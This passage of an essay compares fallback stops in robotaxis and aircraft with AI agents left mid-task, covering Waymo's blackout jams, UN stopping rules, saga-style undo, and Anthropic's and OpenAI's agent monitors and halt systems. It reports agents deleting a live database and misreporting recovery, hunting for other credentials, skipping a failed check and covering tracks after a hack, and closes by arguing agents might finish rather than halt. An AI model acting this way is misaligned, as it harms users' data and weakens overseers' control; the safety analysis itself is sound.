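Koopman, who also analysed the Cruise crash, called the event an "operational management failure" in comments to Fortune. He saw no sign of a software fault in the cars. He thought the company lacked the capacity to help so many at once and should have suspended service as soon as they began having trouble. The example supports his view, because halving the number of cars reduces the load as much as doubling the staff does. Waymo told the supervisors that it had let trips continue so passengers would reach their destinations, according to The Voice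 of San Francisco. That is a good reason to finish trips already under way, but it does little to justify accepting new passengers until 5:55.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes that some Waymo cars in the pictures were blocking others. He speculates that the company treats each car as independent, although clearing a jam may require moving particular cars first. If staff answer the second car in a line before the first, the second still can't move. If half the answers in the example were wasted this way, the ten staff would give only ten useful answers a minute, and 600 cars would end up stopped instead of 400. Managing the queue poorly can therefore leave as many cars stopped as having too few staff. If Smith is right, this would help to explain why the backlog was worse than expected from the staffing figures.

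Smith also questions whether a car that pauses in a live lane has reached a minimal risk condition. He wants the definition to include a minimum standard. He says that if a car stops in traffic where a human driver would not, its system arguably belongs at Level 3, whatever the company calls it.

Waymo says it introduced the checks early on, out of caution, and that they had worked in smaller outages. It thereby concedes much of Koopman's case, since it had let its fleet grow without adjusting a procedure designed for a small one. Waymo calls the event a unique challenge, but Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, denied that it was an edge case, arguing that California loses power all the time.

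The critics disagree about the remedy. Cummings wants the government to require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argued that the jams would have cleared if the cars had been free to act without the human check. Letting them do so would reduce *r* in the formula.

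Waymo has mainly reduced *r*. It can now mark a region as blacked out, so its cars have more context and request fewer checks. It has also added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dead signals, so that managers can act sooner. The company told the supervisors it had improved its staffing for major incidents but would not give numbers. Another robotaxi company, Zoox, says it monitors how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer cars available when necessary. This is probably the most robust of these measures, because it works whatever the cause of the overload.

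### Later stoppages with other causes

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped on the roads of Wuhan. Police received the first reports at 8:57 pm (Caixin, *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads*, 2026). The cars did not pull over, and some stood in the middle lanes of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides (The Next Web, *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan*, 2026). Police said nobody was hurt. GDN Online reported that the doors could be opened, but some passengers hesitated to step out into heavy traffic. Gioino (2026) writes that passengers were trapped for up to two hours.

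The police attributed the event to a "system failure" and were still investigating the next day. Something that the cars shared appears to have broken in Wuhan, whereas in San Francisco the cars worked as designed and an outside event overwhelmed their support. Extra remote staff may be useless in a case like Wuhan's, because a car that can't move can't act on their answers. A way of pulling over that does not depend on whatever has failed would help.

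San Francisco had another mass stoppage on 4 July 2026, after a fireworks show that drew more than 100,000 people to the waterfront. More than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the show's only parking area, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026), and others stopped in traffic lanes and trapped shuttle buses. The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026) reported that several of the cars ran out of battery. *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* (Small, 2026) cites the New York Times as saying that some people were stuck behind the cars for more than three hours.

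A stopped car's computers and sensors keep using power and can eventually drain its battery, as happened in San Francisco. While the car has charge, a remote answer or a gap in the traffic may be enough to get it moving. Once the battery is flat, it needs a crew, who have to get through the jam. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reports that Waymo staff and the fire department took several hours to reach the cars and clear them. The head of the city's firefighters' union described the same chain reaction that Smith had suspected, in which one confused car at the front of a line stops all the cars behind it.

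*Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its San Francisco service again on 18 November 2026, after several cars stopped at flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams. The blackout update was unlikely to have helped, because it tells cars about dead traffic lights. A company that fixes one cause at a time will be unprepared for the next one. San Francisco has asked the state to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size, and to have companies test them in exercises with local agencies.

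### The risk in proceeding "more decisively"

Waymo said its update would let cars cross dark junctions "more decisively". Fewer cars will then stop in the road, but those that cross will do so without a check that sometimes prevented a mistake.

The human check was imperfect, but even an imperfect check can be worth having. The senator's report cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that passed a stopped school bus after a remote employee gave it wrong information. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in one blackout the cars are unsure at 2,000 crossings and would be dangerously wrong at two of them. If staff catch nine mistakes in ten, removing the check adds an average of 1.8 dangerous crossings per blackout. If one in ten of those ends in a serious collision, removing the check causes about one such collision every five or six blackouts. By comparison, stopped cars got in the way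 of three emergency responses on 20 December alone. On these figures, removing the check may well be worthwhile, but only Waymo has the data to replace the invented numbers with real ones.

The check probably matters most at unusual junctions. During the blackout, police officers directed traffic by hand at some of them, where the four-way-stop rule is wrong. The November 2026 recall over manually controlled intersections (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*) shows that the cars could mishandle such junctions, though nothing published links the recall to the blackout update. A truck or low sun may also hide a working signal. If the car receives an alert that the whole area is dark, it is more likely to treat the hidden signal as dead, and it could cross against a red light.

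Waymo could limit this risk by keeping the human check for junctions where the car detects an officer or conflicting evidence, and by having the car pull over before the junction if no one answers within about a minute. Some risk would remain because every car receives the same update. If the new rule is wrong for a certain kind of junction, moving cars across the blackout area will make the same mistake on the same evening.

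## What the 2026 UN rules require of a stop, and who may end it

Waymo's cars drove on without outside help after most of their long stops in the San Francisco blackout. Regulators are still working out where a driverless car may stop and when it may start again without such help. In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted its first rules for vehicles that need no driver. The rules specify when a vehicle must stop, but largely leave the choice of place to the manufacturer.

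### From "minimal" to "mitigated"

The forum is part of UNECE, the UN Economic Commission for Europe. Its UN Regulation No. 185 covers the approval of automated cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light vehicles, according to UNECE (2026). Global Technical Regulation No. 26 applies under a different treaty, which includes the United States. Under that treaty, each country should start adding all or part of the text to its own rules, or explain in writing why it can't, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

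Both texts rely more on evidence from the manufacturer than on pass-or-fail tests, as Japan's representative explained in a session report reproduced in UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). A manufacturer must present a *safety case*, a documented argument that the system is safe enough, and keep reporting how its vehicles perform on the road.

The rules separate automated features that need a fallback user, as at Level 3, from those that don't, according to *The UN GTR for ADS* by the security company AUTOCRYPT. Both kinds fall back to a *mitigated risk condition*. A British paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs lists the reasons for doing so, including collisions, faults, leaving the ODD, a remote order to switch the system off, and a handover that the user fails to complete. In September 2026, four countries and a road safety group proposed that the car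 should also stop itself when there is too little time for a safe handover, rather than give control to an unprepared person.

Earlier texts used "minimal" rather than "mitigated". UN experts had preferred "minimal" to "minimum" in 2020 because the manoeuvre depends on road conditions and the best available solutions, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists a proposal for "mitigated" from February 2025 but not the argument for it, so we can only guess why the word changed. "Minimal" suggests that the car had no safer option, which a lawyer could dispute after any crash, while "mitigated" suggests only that the risk is lower than if the car had driven on. The new word is more accurate, but it gives less assurance of safety. In September 2026, three months after the adoption, the British paper still listed the definition among its open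 questions.

### What a car could do and what it should be able to do

Bryant Walker Smith had found the older term ambiguous too. In a 2022 post for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, he distinguished two meanings of "minimal risk condition". The *attainable* condition is the best state the car can reach, given the limits of its ADS, the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings. The *expected* condition is the state the car should reach given the vehicle and the surroundings, regardless of the ADS's limits. Smith wrote that J3016 defines the term as the attainable condition, but that people often use it to mean the expected one, even in parts of J3016 itself.

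If a mechanically sound car has to stop beside an empty hard shoulder but its ADS can't change lanes, the attainable condition is a stop in the lane and the expected condition is a stop on the shoulder. If the engine has failed and the car can't roll as far as the shoulder, both conditions are a stop in the lane.

Under the first meaning, a less capable ADS has an easier standard to meet. Suppose 300 of a fleet's 1,000 stops end in a traffic lane. In 100 of these, the road or the vehicle made it impossible to stop anywhere else. In the other 200, the ADS wasn't capable enough to stop elsewhere, which the manufacturer could fix with a better system. All 1,000 stops reach the attainable condition, but those 200 fall short of the expected one.

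The attainable condition is still useful for decisions in the moment, because a damaged car can choose only among the things it can do. The expected condition is suited to judging a design, and some rules already set requirements of this kind. UN Regulation No. 157 allows speeds above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes while stopping itself. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's new mandatory standard, published in July 2026, also requires Level 3 vehicles to be able to change lanes in their fallback. The word "mitigated" fits the attainable meaning more easily, so it doesn't remove the ambiguity that Smith described.

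### An unsafe stop that nobody has to report

UNECE's experts are writing a guidance document to explain the new rules. One proposal for it, UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, describes how a fallback should end. The vehicle should be fully stopped with its parking brake on, perhaps with its hazard lights flashing. It might be in its lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in the nearest parking space. According to the proposal, the rules don't specify the end state or how to reach it.

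The experts dealt with nearly 60 requests for changes to the guidance in July 2026 and accepted many of them, though the request on end states does not appear in the summary on GlobalAutoRegs. Canada has since proposed clearer wording for the rules themselves, which would replace "end states" with "possible vehicle resting positions" and require the ADS to select a suitable condition as well as try to reach it. The guidance could be adopted in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

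Manufacturers must report cases in which a vehicle needed to reach a mitigated risk condition and failed. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal on this requirement, points out two gaps. Manufacturers don't have to report a vehicle that stops successfully in an unsafe place, and the regulation does not define such a place. They also don't have to report conflicts with other traffic during the fallback. According to UNECE, manufacturers report collisions separately as critical occurrences.

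The July revision left the first gap open. It replaced wording about the chosen stopping place with a test of whether the vehicle reached a safe state in the way the manufacturer's safety case describes. A stop in a fast lane could therefore not count as a failure, provided the safety case allows such stops and nobody hits the car.

If a fleet made 200 unsafe stops a year and one in 500 led to a serious collision, there would be about a two-in-three chance of no serious collision that year, and the regulator might conclude that the stopping places were fine. The regulator would find the problem much sooner from reports of the stops themselves. Companies can't report "unsafe" places consistently until someone defines them, so it would be easier to have them report every stop in a traffic lane, with its location and duration.

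The experts agreed to look later at collisions to which a stopping place may have contributed, and to explain later how the fallback should differ between vehicles with and without a fallback user. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) had objected to draft wording that let driverless features meet a lower standard, and argued that both kinds should aim for a safe and lawful stopping place after leaving the ODD. Britain has suggested considering what a vehicle should do when expected remote support does not arrive, as happened to Waymo in the blackout. The group that will handle these questions has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals.

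### Who may end the stop

ISO 23793-1 (2024), a standard for light vehicles at Levels 3 to 5, goes further than the UN rules by setting out when a car may switch between a lane stop and a shoulder stop partway through a stop. It gives only general principles for choosing between the two. A second part, still in draft, covers tests for shoulder stops.

In the EU, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, last amended in March 2026, governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. It defines a minimal risk manoeuvre as one that stops the vehicle "in a safe condition". It therefore treats a minimal risk condition as safe by definition, a view that Stolte and colleagues rejected.

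Kröger and Brettin compare what these texts and two national laws require before a stopped car may move again.

| Rule | Condition for ending the stop |
|---|---|
| ISO 23793-1 | A person must always be involved |
| EU regulation | The car's self-checks, an operator, or both must confirm that the cause has gone |
| German rules | A remote operator must approve a manoeuvre the car proposes, or choose among several |
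| Swiss rules | As in Germany, but if the ADS can't move the car, only a driver on site may do so |

The first two rows conflict. If rain stops a car and then passes, the EU text appears to let the car check itself and drive on, while the ISO standard makes it wait for a person. If all of Waymo's 1,593 long stops in San Francisco had counted as minimal risk conditions, the ISO rule would have required a human decision for each, on an evening when the staff were already overwhelmed.

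Requiring a person's approval to end a stop offers more protection after a crash, but only if the rule covers the first stop after the impact. Cruise's taxi stood still for a twentieth of a second before it dragged the pedestrian. Its software had already selected a final stopping place further on, so a rule about leaving a minimal risk condition might not have applied to that first halt.

On a literal reading, the EU's condition also forbids a car stopped in a motorway lane by a lasting sensor fault from moving even to the hard shoulder, because the cause of the stop remains. Kröger and Brettin found no instructions for removing such a car, and nothing specific on partial failures, such as the loss of a backup power supply. The EU leaves the procedure after a stop to the manufacturer's operating manual.

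### Braking without looking

A remote operator can help only while the connection works. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin et al.) examines what happens when it fails. In the paper's example, an automated car reaches roadworks outside its ODD and a remote operator guides it through. Halfway along, the connection degrades. The operator can't control the car properly, and its ADS wasn't designed for these surroundings. The car might hit a worker, or brake so hard that the vehicle behind runs into it.

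J3016 does not directly address this case. It calls for a fallback when a system fails or leaves its ODD, but this car left its ODD before the connection failed. For a lost connection, the standard refers to a failure mitigation strategy such as stopping in the lane, which it distinguishes from reaching a minimal risk condition.

Under the paper's definitions, a manoeuvre made without analysing the surroundings can't be called a "minimal risk manoeuvre", even if it ends in a minimal risk condition, as any manoeuvre can. Some of the same researchers had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on a city street and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied the braking and the following driver's reaction time, and concluded that, on their assumptions, this fallback can be unsafe.

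A short calculation with invented figures illustrates the difficulty. Two cars travel at the same speed *v*. The first brakes at *a*, and the driver behind reacts after *t* seconds and brakes at *b*. To avoid a collision here, the gap between them must be at least

*vt* + *v*² ÷ 2*b* − *v*² ÷ 2*a*

At 50 km/h, with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and *b* at 6 metres per second squared, the results are as follows.

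| Braking of the first car | Distance it needs to stop | Gap needed behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 12 m | 25 m |
| 4 m/s² | 24 m | 13 m |

To avoid a collision, a car needs to brake gently if another car is 20 metres behind it, or hard if a worker is standing 15 metres ahead. If it detects neither the other car nor the worker, it has no basis for choosing how hard to brake.

The paper mainly proposes allowing remote operation only where the car can perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, using a separate system built only for that. The safety argument would then no longer depend on the radio link, whose reliability is almost impossible to guarantee. The new system would need sensors that work in the roadworks where the ADS does not, but stopping safely there should be easier than driving through.

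Even this system could fail. The Emergency Stop in Fu and colleagues' design is blind because no remaining part of the system can detect the vehicle's surroundings. A blind stop may still be the best choice at that point, so designers have to make such failures very rare.

### Staying, limping or rejoining

After a car has stopped safely, someone still has to decide what to do with it. Kröger and Brettin study this decision for privately owned cars with a remote operator. They sort nearly 30 causes of a stop into three groups: failures and changed conditions within the operational design domain (ODD), reaching the limits of the ODD, and events the designers did not plan for, including combinations they dismissed as too improbable.

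The operator's options depend on the cause and on where the car is standing.

| Where the car stopped | After a fault | At an ODD limit or after an unexpected event |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway lane | Check whether it can limp to the shoulder | Check at once whether it can continue the trip |
| Motorway shoulder | Stay, limp to the next exit or rejoin, whichever is least risky | Rejoin if the problem has passed and won't soon recur, otherwise stay or limp to an exit |
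| City traffic lane | Move aside, unless moving would raise the risk | Move aside slowly, unless driving outside the ODD is too risky |
| City roadside | Stay and arrange a repair | Rejoin if the cause has gone and it is safe, otherwise wait |

To follow such decisions further, Kröger and Brettin held two brainstorming sessions with up to eight experts and drew *scenario trees* for five of the causes. A tree starts with one cause, such as a failed power supply, and branches at each yes-or-no question, such as whether the backup is working or whether the operator can reach the car. Each path leads to an end state. Ten such questions can produce as many as 1,024 end states, so the group had to make many assumptions to keep the trees manageable.

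In most cases, the car could begin its manoeuvre safely and reach a stop. In some, it would have kept driving in violation of traffic rules or in conditions it wasn't designed for. Like Waymo's entries into closed lanes, these cases raise the question of whether someone outside the car should monitor it continuously. Many paths ended with the car back on the road for a while, sometimes with a partly defective automated driving system.

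Designers can use the branches to find outcomes they have overlooked. But the branches have no probabilities, so an operator can't use them to judge whether it is safer in a particular case to stay stopped or drive on in a degraded mode. Manufacturers would need data on real stops to work that out.

The operator also has to judge the situation mainly through the stopped car's own sensors, which may be what failed. One person may oversee several cars and may have to act suddenly after a long period with little to do. Kröger and Brettin find it paradoxical to rely on a person here, since engineers built the system to remove human error, an irony Bainbridge had described in 1983. They expect operators to make mistakes, though fewer with experience, and think that cars could eventually handle much of the task themselves. They consider outside help indispensable in the early years.

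Some stops leave the operator with no acceptable choice. If a car with damaged steering stops in the middle lane of a motorway, it may be too dangerous either to leave it there or to move it. The operator can choose the lesser risk, but may then face legal trouble for knowingly taking it. Whoever allowed the car onto that road had more freedom to prevent the problem.

### What it costs to avoid such roads

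This is why Kröger and Brettin would keep cars off roads that offer no acceptable stopping place. How much this rule restricts travel depends more on which roads it excludes than on how many. A single bridge without a hard shoulder can cut off everything on the other side. If a random tenth of road sections are off limits and a typical trip uses five sections, 59 percent of trips avoid them all (0.9⁵). The other 41 percent need a detour or a person who can drive the excluded sections.

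This may be a small nuisance for a private car owner with a licence, because the bridge's location is known in advance and the car can request a handover in good time. It may rule out the trip for someone who can't drive. A robotaxi company has to take the detour or turn the passenger down.

A detour can add more risk than it removes. Suppose a car has to stop itself once every 20,000 kilometres. It will stop on a two-kilometre bridge with no shoulder once in 10,000 crossings. If each stop lasts half an hour and carries the 1,520 in a million chance of a serious collision from the earlier motorway example, the risk per crossing is about 0.15 in a million. If avoiding the bridge adds 15 kilometres on ordinary roads, where the car has a serious collision once every 20 million kilometres, the detour adds a risk of 0.75 in a million, five times the risk it removes.

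With these invented figures, the detour would make sense only if it were shorter than about three kilometres, or if the car had to stop itself more often than once every 4,000 kilometres. A ban based only on how dangerous the stopping place is can therefore make travel more dangerous overall. Such a ban makes more sense for a new system that stops often, and the system's maker could relax the ban as stops become rarer.

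The limit can also vary with conditions. Kröger and Brettin cite earlier work on restricted ODDs, in which a car with reduced abilities keeps driving within narrower limits, for example more slowly in freezing weather. In the bridge example, if fog made stops ten times as frequent, the risk per crossing would rise to about 1.5 in a million, twice that of the detour. The car should use the bridge on clear days and take the detour when fog is forecast, unless the fog makes the detour just as dangerous.

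## Applying the precedents to AI agents

A stopped car is in one place, so an operator can look at it and decide whether to move it. An AI agent that stops, however, may leave a job half done in several computer systems, and somebody first has to find out what state each system is in.

An *AI agent* is a program in which a language model carries out a task by calling *tools*, other programs that can search files, run commands or change a database. The model writes a request, the tool acts on it and returns a result, and the model uses the result to choose its next request. Stopping the model prevents further requests, but a command it has already sent may keep running.

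### Moving customer records in five steps

Suppose an agent has to move 10,000 customer records from an old database to a new one while customers keep placing orders. The company and its figures are invented. The agent works in five steps:

1. Copy the records into the new database.
2. Block changes to the old database, and copy whatever changed during step 1.
3. Point the website and then the billing program to the new database, and lift the block.
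4. Send the customers' new account numbers to an outside payment company.
5. Delete the old records.

| Step | If the agent halts halfway | If it undoes the step | If it finishes the step | Least risky choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Copy | The old database works as before, and the partial copy goes out of date | It deletes the partial copy, and must not delete anything else | A full copy exists, but nothing uses it yet | Halt |
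| 2. Block and catch up | Nobody can order until someone lifts the block | Orders resume on the old database | The databases match, but the block remains | Undo, unless step 3 can follow at once |
| 3. Switch | The website and the billing program use different databases, and the block remains | Orders resume on the old database | Orders resume on the new database | Finish if the new database works, otherwise undo |
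| 4. Notify | The payment company has a mixture of old and new numbers | It sends the old numbers again, but past payments keep the new ones | The payment company has only new numbers | Finish, or halt if the company accepts both kinds of number |
| 5. Delete | Some old records remain, which does little harm | Only a backup can bring the deleted records back | The old records are gone | Halt, preferably before deleting anything |

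Halting is safest at the beginning and the end, and worst in the middle. If the website takes two orders a minute and a person arrives 45 minutes after a halt in step 2, the company loses 90 orders. Lifting the block takes a few seconds, but the company would have to block orders again for a second attempt. Finishing steps 2 and 3 would avoid that, but might take four more minutes and lose the company eight orders.

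Once step 3 is complete, new orders go into the new database, so going back would require copying them into the old one. Software engineers call such a point of commitment a *pivot*. It is much like the alert height in an automatic landing, except that after the switch the agent can wait for days before deleting anything.

Having the database lift the block automatically after five minutes is an obvious safeguard for step 2, but it can conflict with another sensible precaution, the agent's halt. If the agent halts halfway through step 3, the block will still lift, and the website will take orders in the new database while the billing program still reads the old one. Two sensible precautions also conflicted in the police drone that came down on a balcony in Poole.

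It would be better for both programs to read a single setting to find the current database, because changing one setting leaves no halfway state. The system should also refuse the change if the block has already lapsed, because the old database may by then hold orders that the new one lacks.

### Checkpoints and repeatable operations

A *checkpoint* is a saved record of finished work that lets an interrupted job resume. In step 1, the agent could copy the records in 100 batches of 100 and save a checkpoint after each batch.

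Suppose the connection fails just after the agent sends batch 37. The agent can't tell whether the database stored the batch. If the request was to add 100 records, sending it again may create 100 duplicates. If the request was to make sure that customers 3,601 to 3,700 exist with certain details, sending it twice has the same effect as sending it once. Engineers call this second kind of operation *idempotent*. The article *fault tolerance and data consistency using distributed sagas* illustrates the need for idempotence with a travel booking that fails partway. The customer may then try again and book every item twice.

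Even a repeatable operation can do harm if it runs too late. After step 3, a customer might change their address in the new database. An agent that resumed from an old checkpoint and repeated batch 37 would put the old address back. A version number on each record prevents this if the database rejects older versions.

### Undoing work that others have already seen

Some steps can't simply be repeated until they work, so the agent needs a way back. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, addressed a related problem in databases. A long transaction held on to resources for so long that it delayed many short ones. They proposed splitting it into a *saga*, a sequence of smaller transactions between which other work can proceed. Each step *T* that may need reversing has a *compensating transaction* *C*. The database system guarantees that one of two sequences takes place:

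*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ

*T*₁, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₁

In a saga, either every step finishes, or the system compensates for the completed steps in reverse order. In their abstract, Garcia-Molina and Salem describe compensation as amending a partial execution. This is weaker than restoring the original state, because other programs may have already used the intermediate results. For example, a refund compensates for a payment, but the customer may have gone overdrawn before the refund arrived.

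Sagas later spread to jobs that involve several services. Reactive Design Patterns' *Saga* explains that locking all the services until a job is complete is inefficient, and can be impossible when the network between them fails. Instead, each service makes its own quick change and has a compensating action ready in case the job fails.

An agent's compensating actions should be ready before its first step, and a simple program should run them so that they still work when the model has stopped. The program also needs reliable information about what to undo. If the agent has wrongly concluded that 200 existing records in the new database are its own copies, an undo command based on that conclusion will delete them. Similarly, Cruise's taxi pulled over because its fallback relied on the system's own mistaken conclusion. Labelling each copy when the agent creates it would help the undo program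 identify the copies more reliably.

### Two kinds of damage by agents

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He reported that the agent had deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to change nothing. The agent wrote that a rollback could not recover the data. Lemkin tried one anyway and it worked. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would separate development databases from live ones.

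If Lemkin had trusted the messages, he might have rebuilt the records by hand. A person deciding how to recover should therefore rely on the backup system's records, not on the account of the agent that caused the damage.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes similar incidents from the company's internal log. In one, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted branches (separate lines of work on a program) from a shared server after misinterpreting an instruction. In another, it tried to restructure a live database.

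In two more of Anthropic's examples, the agent never started a fallback. One agent met a login error and began searching for other credentials. Another agent's command to install new software failed a preliminary check, and the agent reran it with an option that skipped the check. Each agent should have stopped at the error but tried to work around it. Uber's car failed to act because it predicted no collision, whereas these agents had an explicit error message. A more capable agent can find more workarounds, so the limit has to be built into the tools and permissions as well as the model's instructions.

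### How people supervise coding agents

By default, Claude Code asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Users approve 93 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic. This rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, because most requests are probably harmless. If five requests in 1,000 are dangerous, a user who refuses 70 of the 1,000 may have caught all five or none. A company could measure how many dangerous requests users catch by planting requests it knows to be dangerous.

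Anthropic thinks that people stop paying close attention after enough requests for approval. The programmer Simon Willison agrees, and thinks an automatic check is better than asking a person to click "OK" every few steps.

Other figures come from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, an Anthropic study of 2026, as summarised by jc-aiwiki.

| Measure | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
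| Sessions in which the agent runs without asking for approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | 5% | About 9% |

Experienced users seem to stop approving each action and instead watch the agent's overall work, stepping in when something looks wrong. That may be a better use of their attention. But they may also give the agent harder tasks, which would lead to more interruptions even if they watched no more closely. The blog post *Claude Code Auto Mode* reports another result from the study, that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification twice as often as people interrupt it, which is encouraging only if it asks about the right things.

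The typical turn lasts 45 seconds, so most users have little to watch. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th-percentile turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, which exceeds Bainbridge's half-hour limit for keeping effective watch. A user who looks away for most of a long turn and then presses "stop" may interrupt the agent in the middle of step 2 without knowing that orders are blocked.

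### An automatic monitor that can say no

Anthropic's auto mode replaces most approvals with a *classifier*, a second model that checks actions before they run. Reading files and editing those inside the project need no check, partly because the project's version history lets people review the edits. Other actions go through a quick filter that errs towards blocking, and the classifier reasons at length only about those the filter flags.

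| | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases of overstepping) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions missed (1,000 artificial data leaks) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the needless blocks, but it lets more than twice as many dangerous actions through. Because there were only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent. Willison, discussing later results in August 2026, noted that auto mode would still have failed to prevent 11 percent of cases.

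When auto mode blocks an action, the agent keeps working in a kind of degraded mode and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, the system stops the agent and hands over to the user. If no user is present, it ends the program.

Anthropic's decision not to stop the agent at the first block makes sense, because stopping every time would make long tasks almost impossible. At the measured rate, an agent that takes 500 checked actions has about an 87 percent chance of at least one needless block, assuming the errors are independent. The limit of 20 blocks creates a similar problem for longer tasks. After 5,000 checked actions, an agent that has done nothing wrong has a roughly even chance of having reached the limit. A limit on blocks per 1,000 actions would suit long tasks better.

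The classifier judges one action at a time, which could cause trouble in the database example. Suppose it lets the agent block changes in step 2, but then refuses the switch to the new database, a second attempt at the switch, and the command to lift the block, because all three affect a live system. After these three refusals in a row, the program ends if no user is present, leaving the shop closed. The person who sets the task should authorise the whole sequence in advance, including the commands that undo it.

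Auto mode resembles the F-16's run-time assurance, with the classifier as the monitor. Anthropic keeps the agent's explanations and tool results away from the classifier, so that neither can lead it to a bad decision. But the classifier is a language model, and nobody has proved that it works. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

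Explicit rules are easier to verify. Haoyu Wang, Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun proposed a language for such rules in *AgentSpec* (2025). Each rule specifies an event to watch for, a condition to test and a response, such as stopping the action or asking the user. In their experiments, the rules prevented more than 90 percent of unsafe actions by coding agents and took only milliseconds to check. Writing enough of them is difficult. A rule can forbid deleting a live database, but it is hard to write one that covers every action a particular customer didn't intend.

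Edward Chang and Longling Geng applied compensating transactions to groups of agents in *SagaLLM* (2025). Their system stores the state of the work outside the models, has separate agents check the results, and undoes completed steps when a later one fails. They tested it on planning problems, where errors do less harm than in a live database because no customers depend on the plan yet.

### What a handover message has to contain

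Researchers have timed thousands of drivers as they took over from an automated car, but seem to have published little on people who take over an AI agent's unfinished work. The driving and aviation cases suggest that these people need to know what went wrong and what the current situation is. Flight 447's central display listed the systems that had been lost but not the fault that caused the losses, and a request to intervene does not by itself show a driver the surrounding traffic.

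In step 2 of the example, a useful message might read:

> Customers can't place orders. I blocked changes to the old database at 14:02, and the block will lift by itself at 14:07. The website and the billing program still use the old database. The new one holds all 10,000 records, but 60 may be out of date because the connection failed. Running "cancel migration" would reopen the shop now, keep the old database in use and delete nothing. I have not contacted the payment company.

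The message begins with the harm under way and the time left, because these determine how fast the person has to act. It then gives the current state and separates what the agent has confirmed from what it has not. It offers a safe action that works even if the person doesn't yet understand the fault, much as pilots can hold a known nose angle and thrust before they look for the cause. The last sentence saves the person from having to check whether any effects have already spread outside the company.

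A program should fill in most of this from the databases, because the agent may have lost track of its actions, and some agents have hidden theirs. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and at times tried to cover their tracks, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). The agent should therefore not have permission to edit the log that a handover relies on.

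The agent should also say in its message what will happen if nobody replies. Waymo's cars blocked junctions while they waited for overloaded remote staff, and an agent that waits for an answer in step 2 would block orders in the same way.

### Should an agent ever delay a halt?

When Microsoft published its draft code of conduct for AI models in September 2026, Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, called the Hugging Face hack a warning shot. The draft would require Microsoft's models never to resist correction or shutdown. It would also count any breach of the code as a failure, so a model that can finish a task only by breaking a rule should leave the task unfinished. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the 37-page document is meant to guide models from 2027.

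This would discourage the kind of workaround in Anthropic's log. But "fail the task" doesn't specify what state the databases should be left in. An agent that gives up halfway through step 3 obeys the rule but leaves the website and the billing program on different databases.

OpenAI has built a way to halt models from outside. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, covers safeguards from training to public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that in research, models train without an internet connection, and the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online.

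OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains the mechanism. A monitoring model examines the reasoning and actions of the model under training, and it can raise an alert or pause the job. To stop a job, the monitor sends the job's identity to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission and refuses. The delay can reach 35 seconds because this software temporarily stores earlier permissions. OpenAI is trying to shorten it.

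If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the software refuses all requests. This is a good fail-safe design for research, because halting a training run mostly just wastes computing time. The halted run is like the lift whose brake closes when the power fails. Agents that work for customers are more like cars in traffic, where a sudden stop can cause harm. Control Room covers research, and OpenAI says it has separate means of shutting down its public services.

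Suppose a company halts 10,000 customers' agents at the same moment, and each agent spends 2 percent of its time at a point where a halt does damage. The halt will damage about 200 jobs, which will all need help at once. This seems to be a reason to let an agent finish what it is doing if it predicts that stopping would be harmful.

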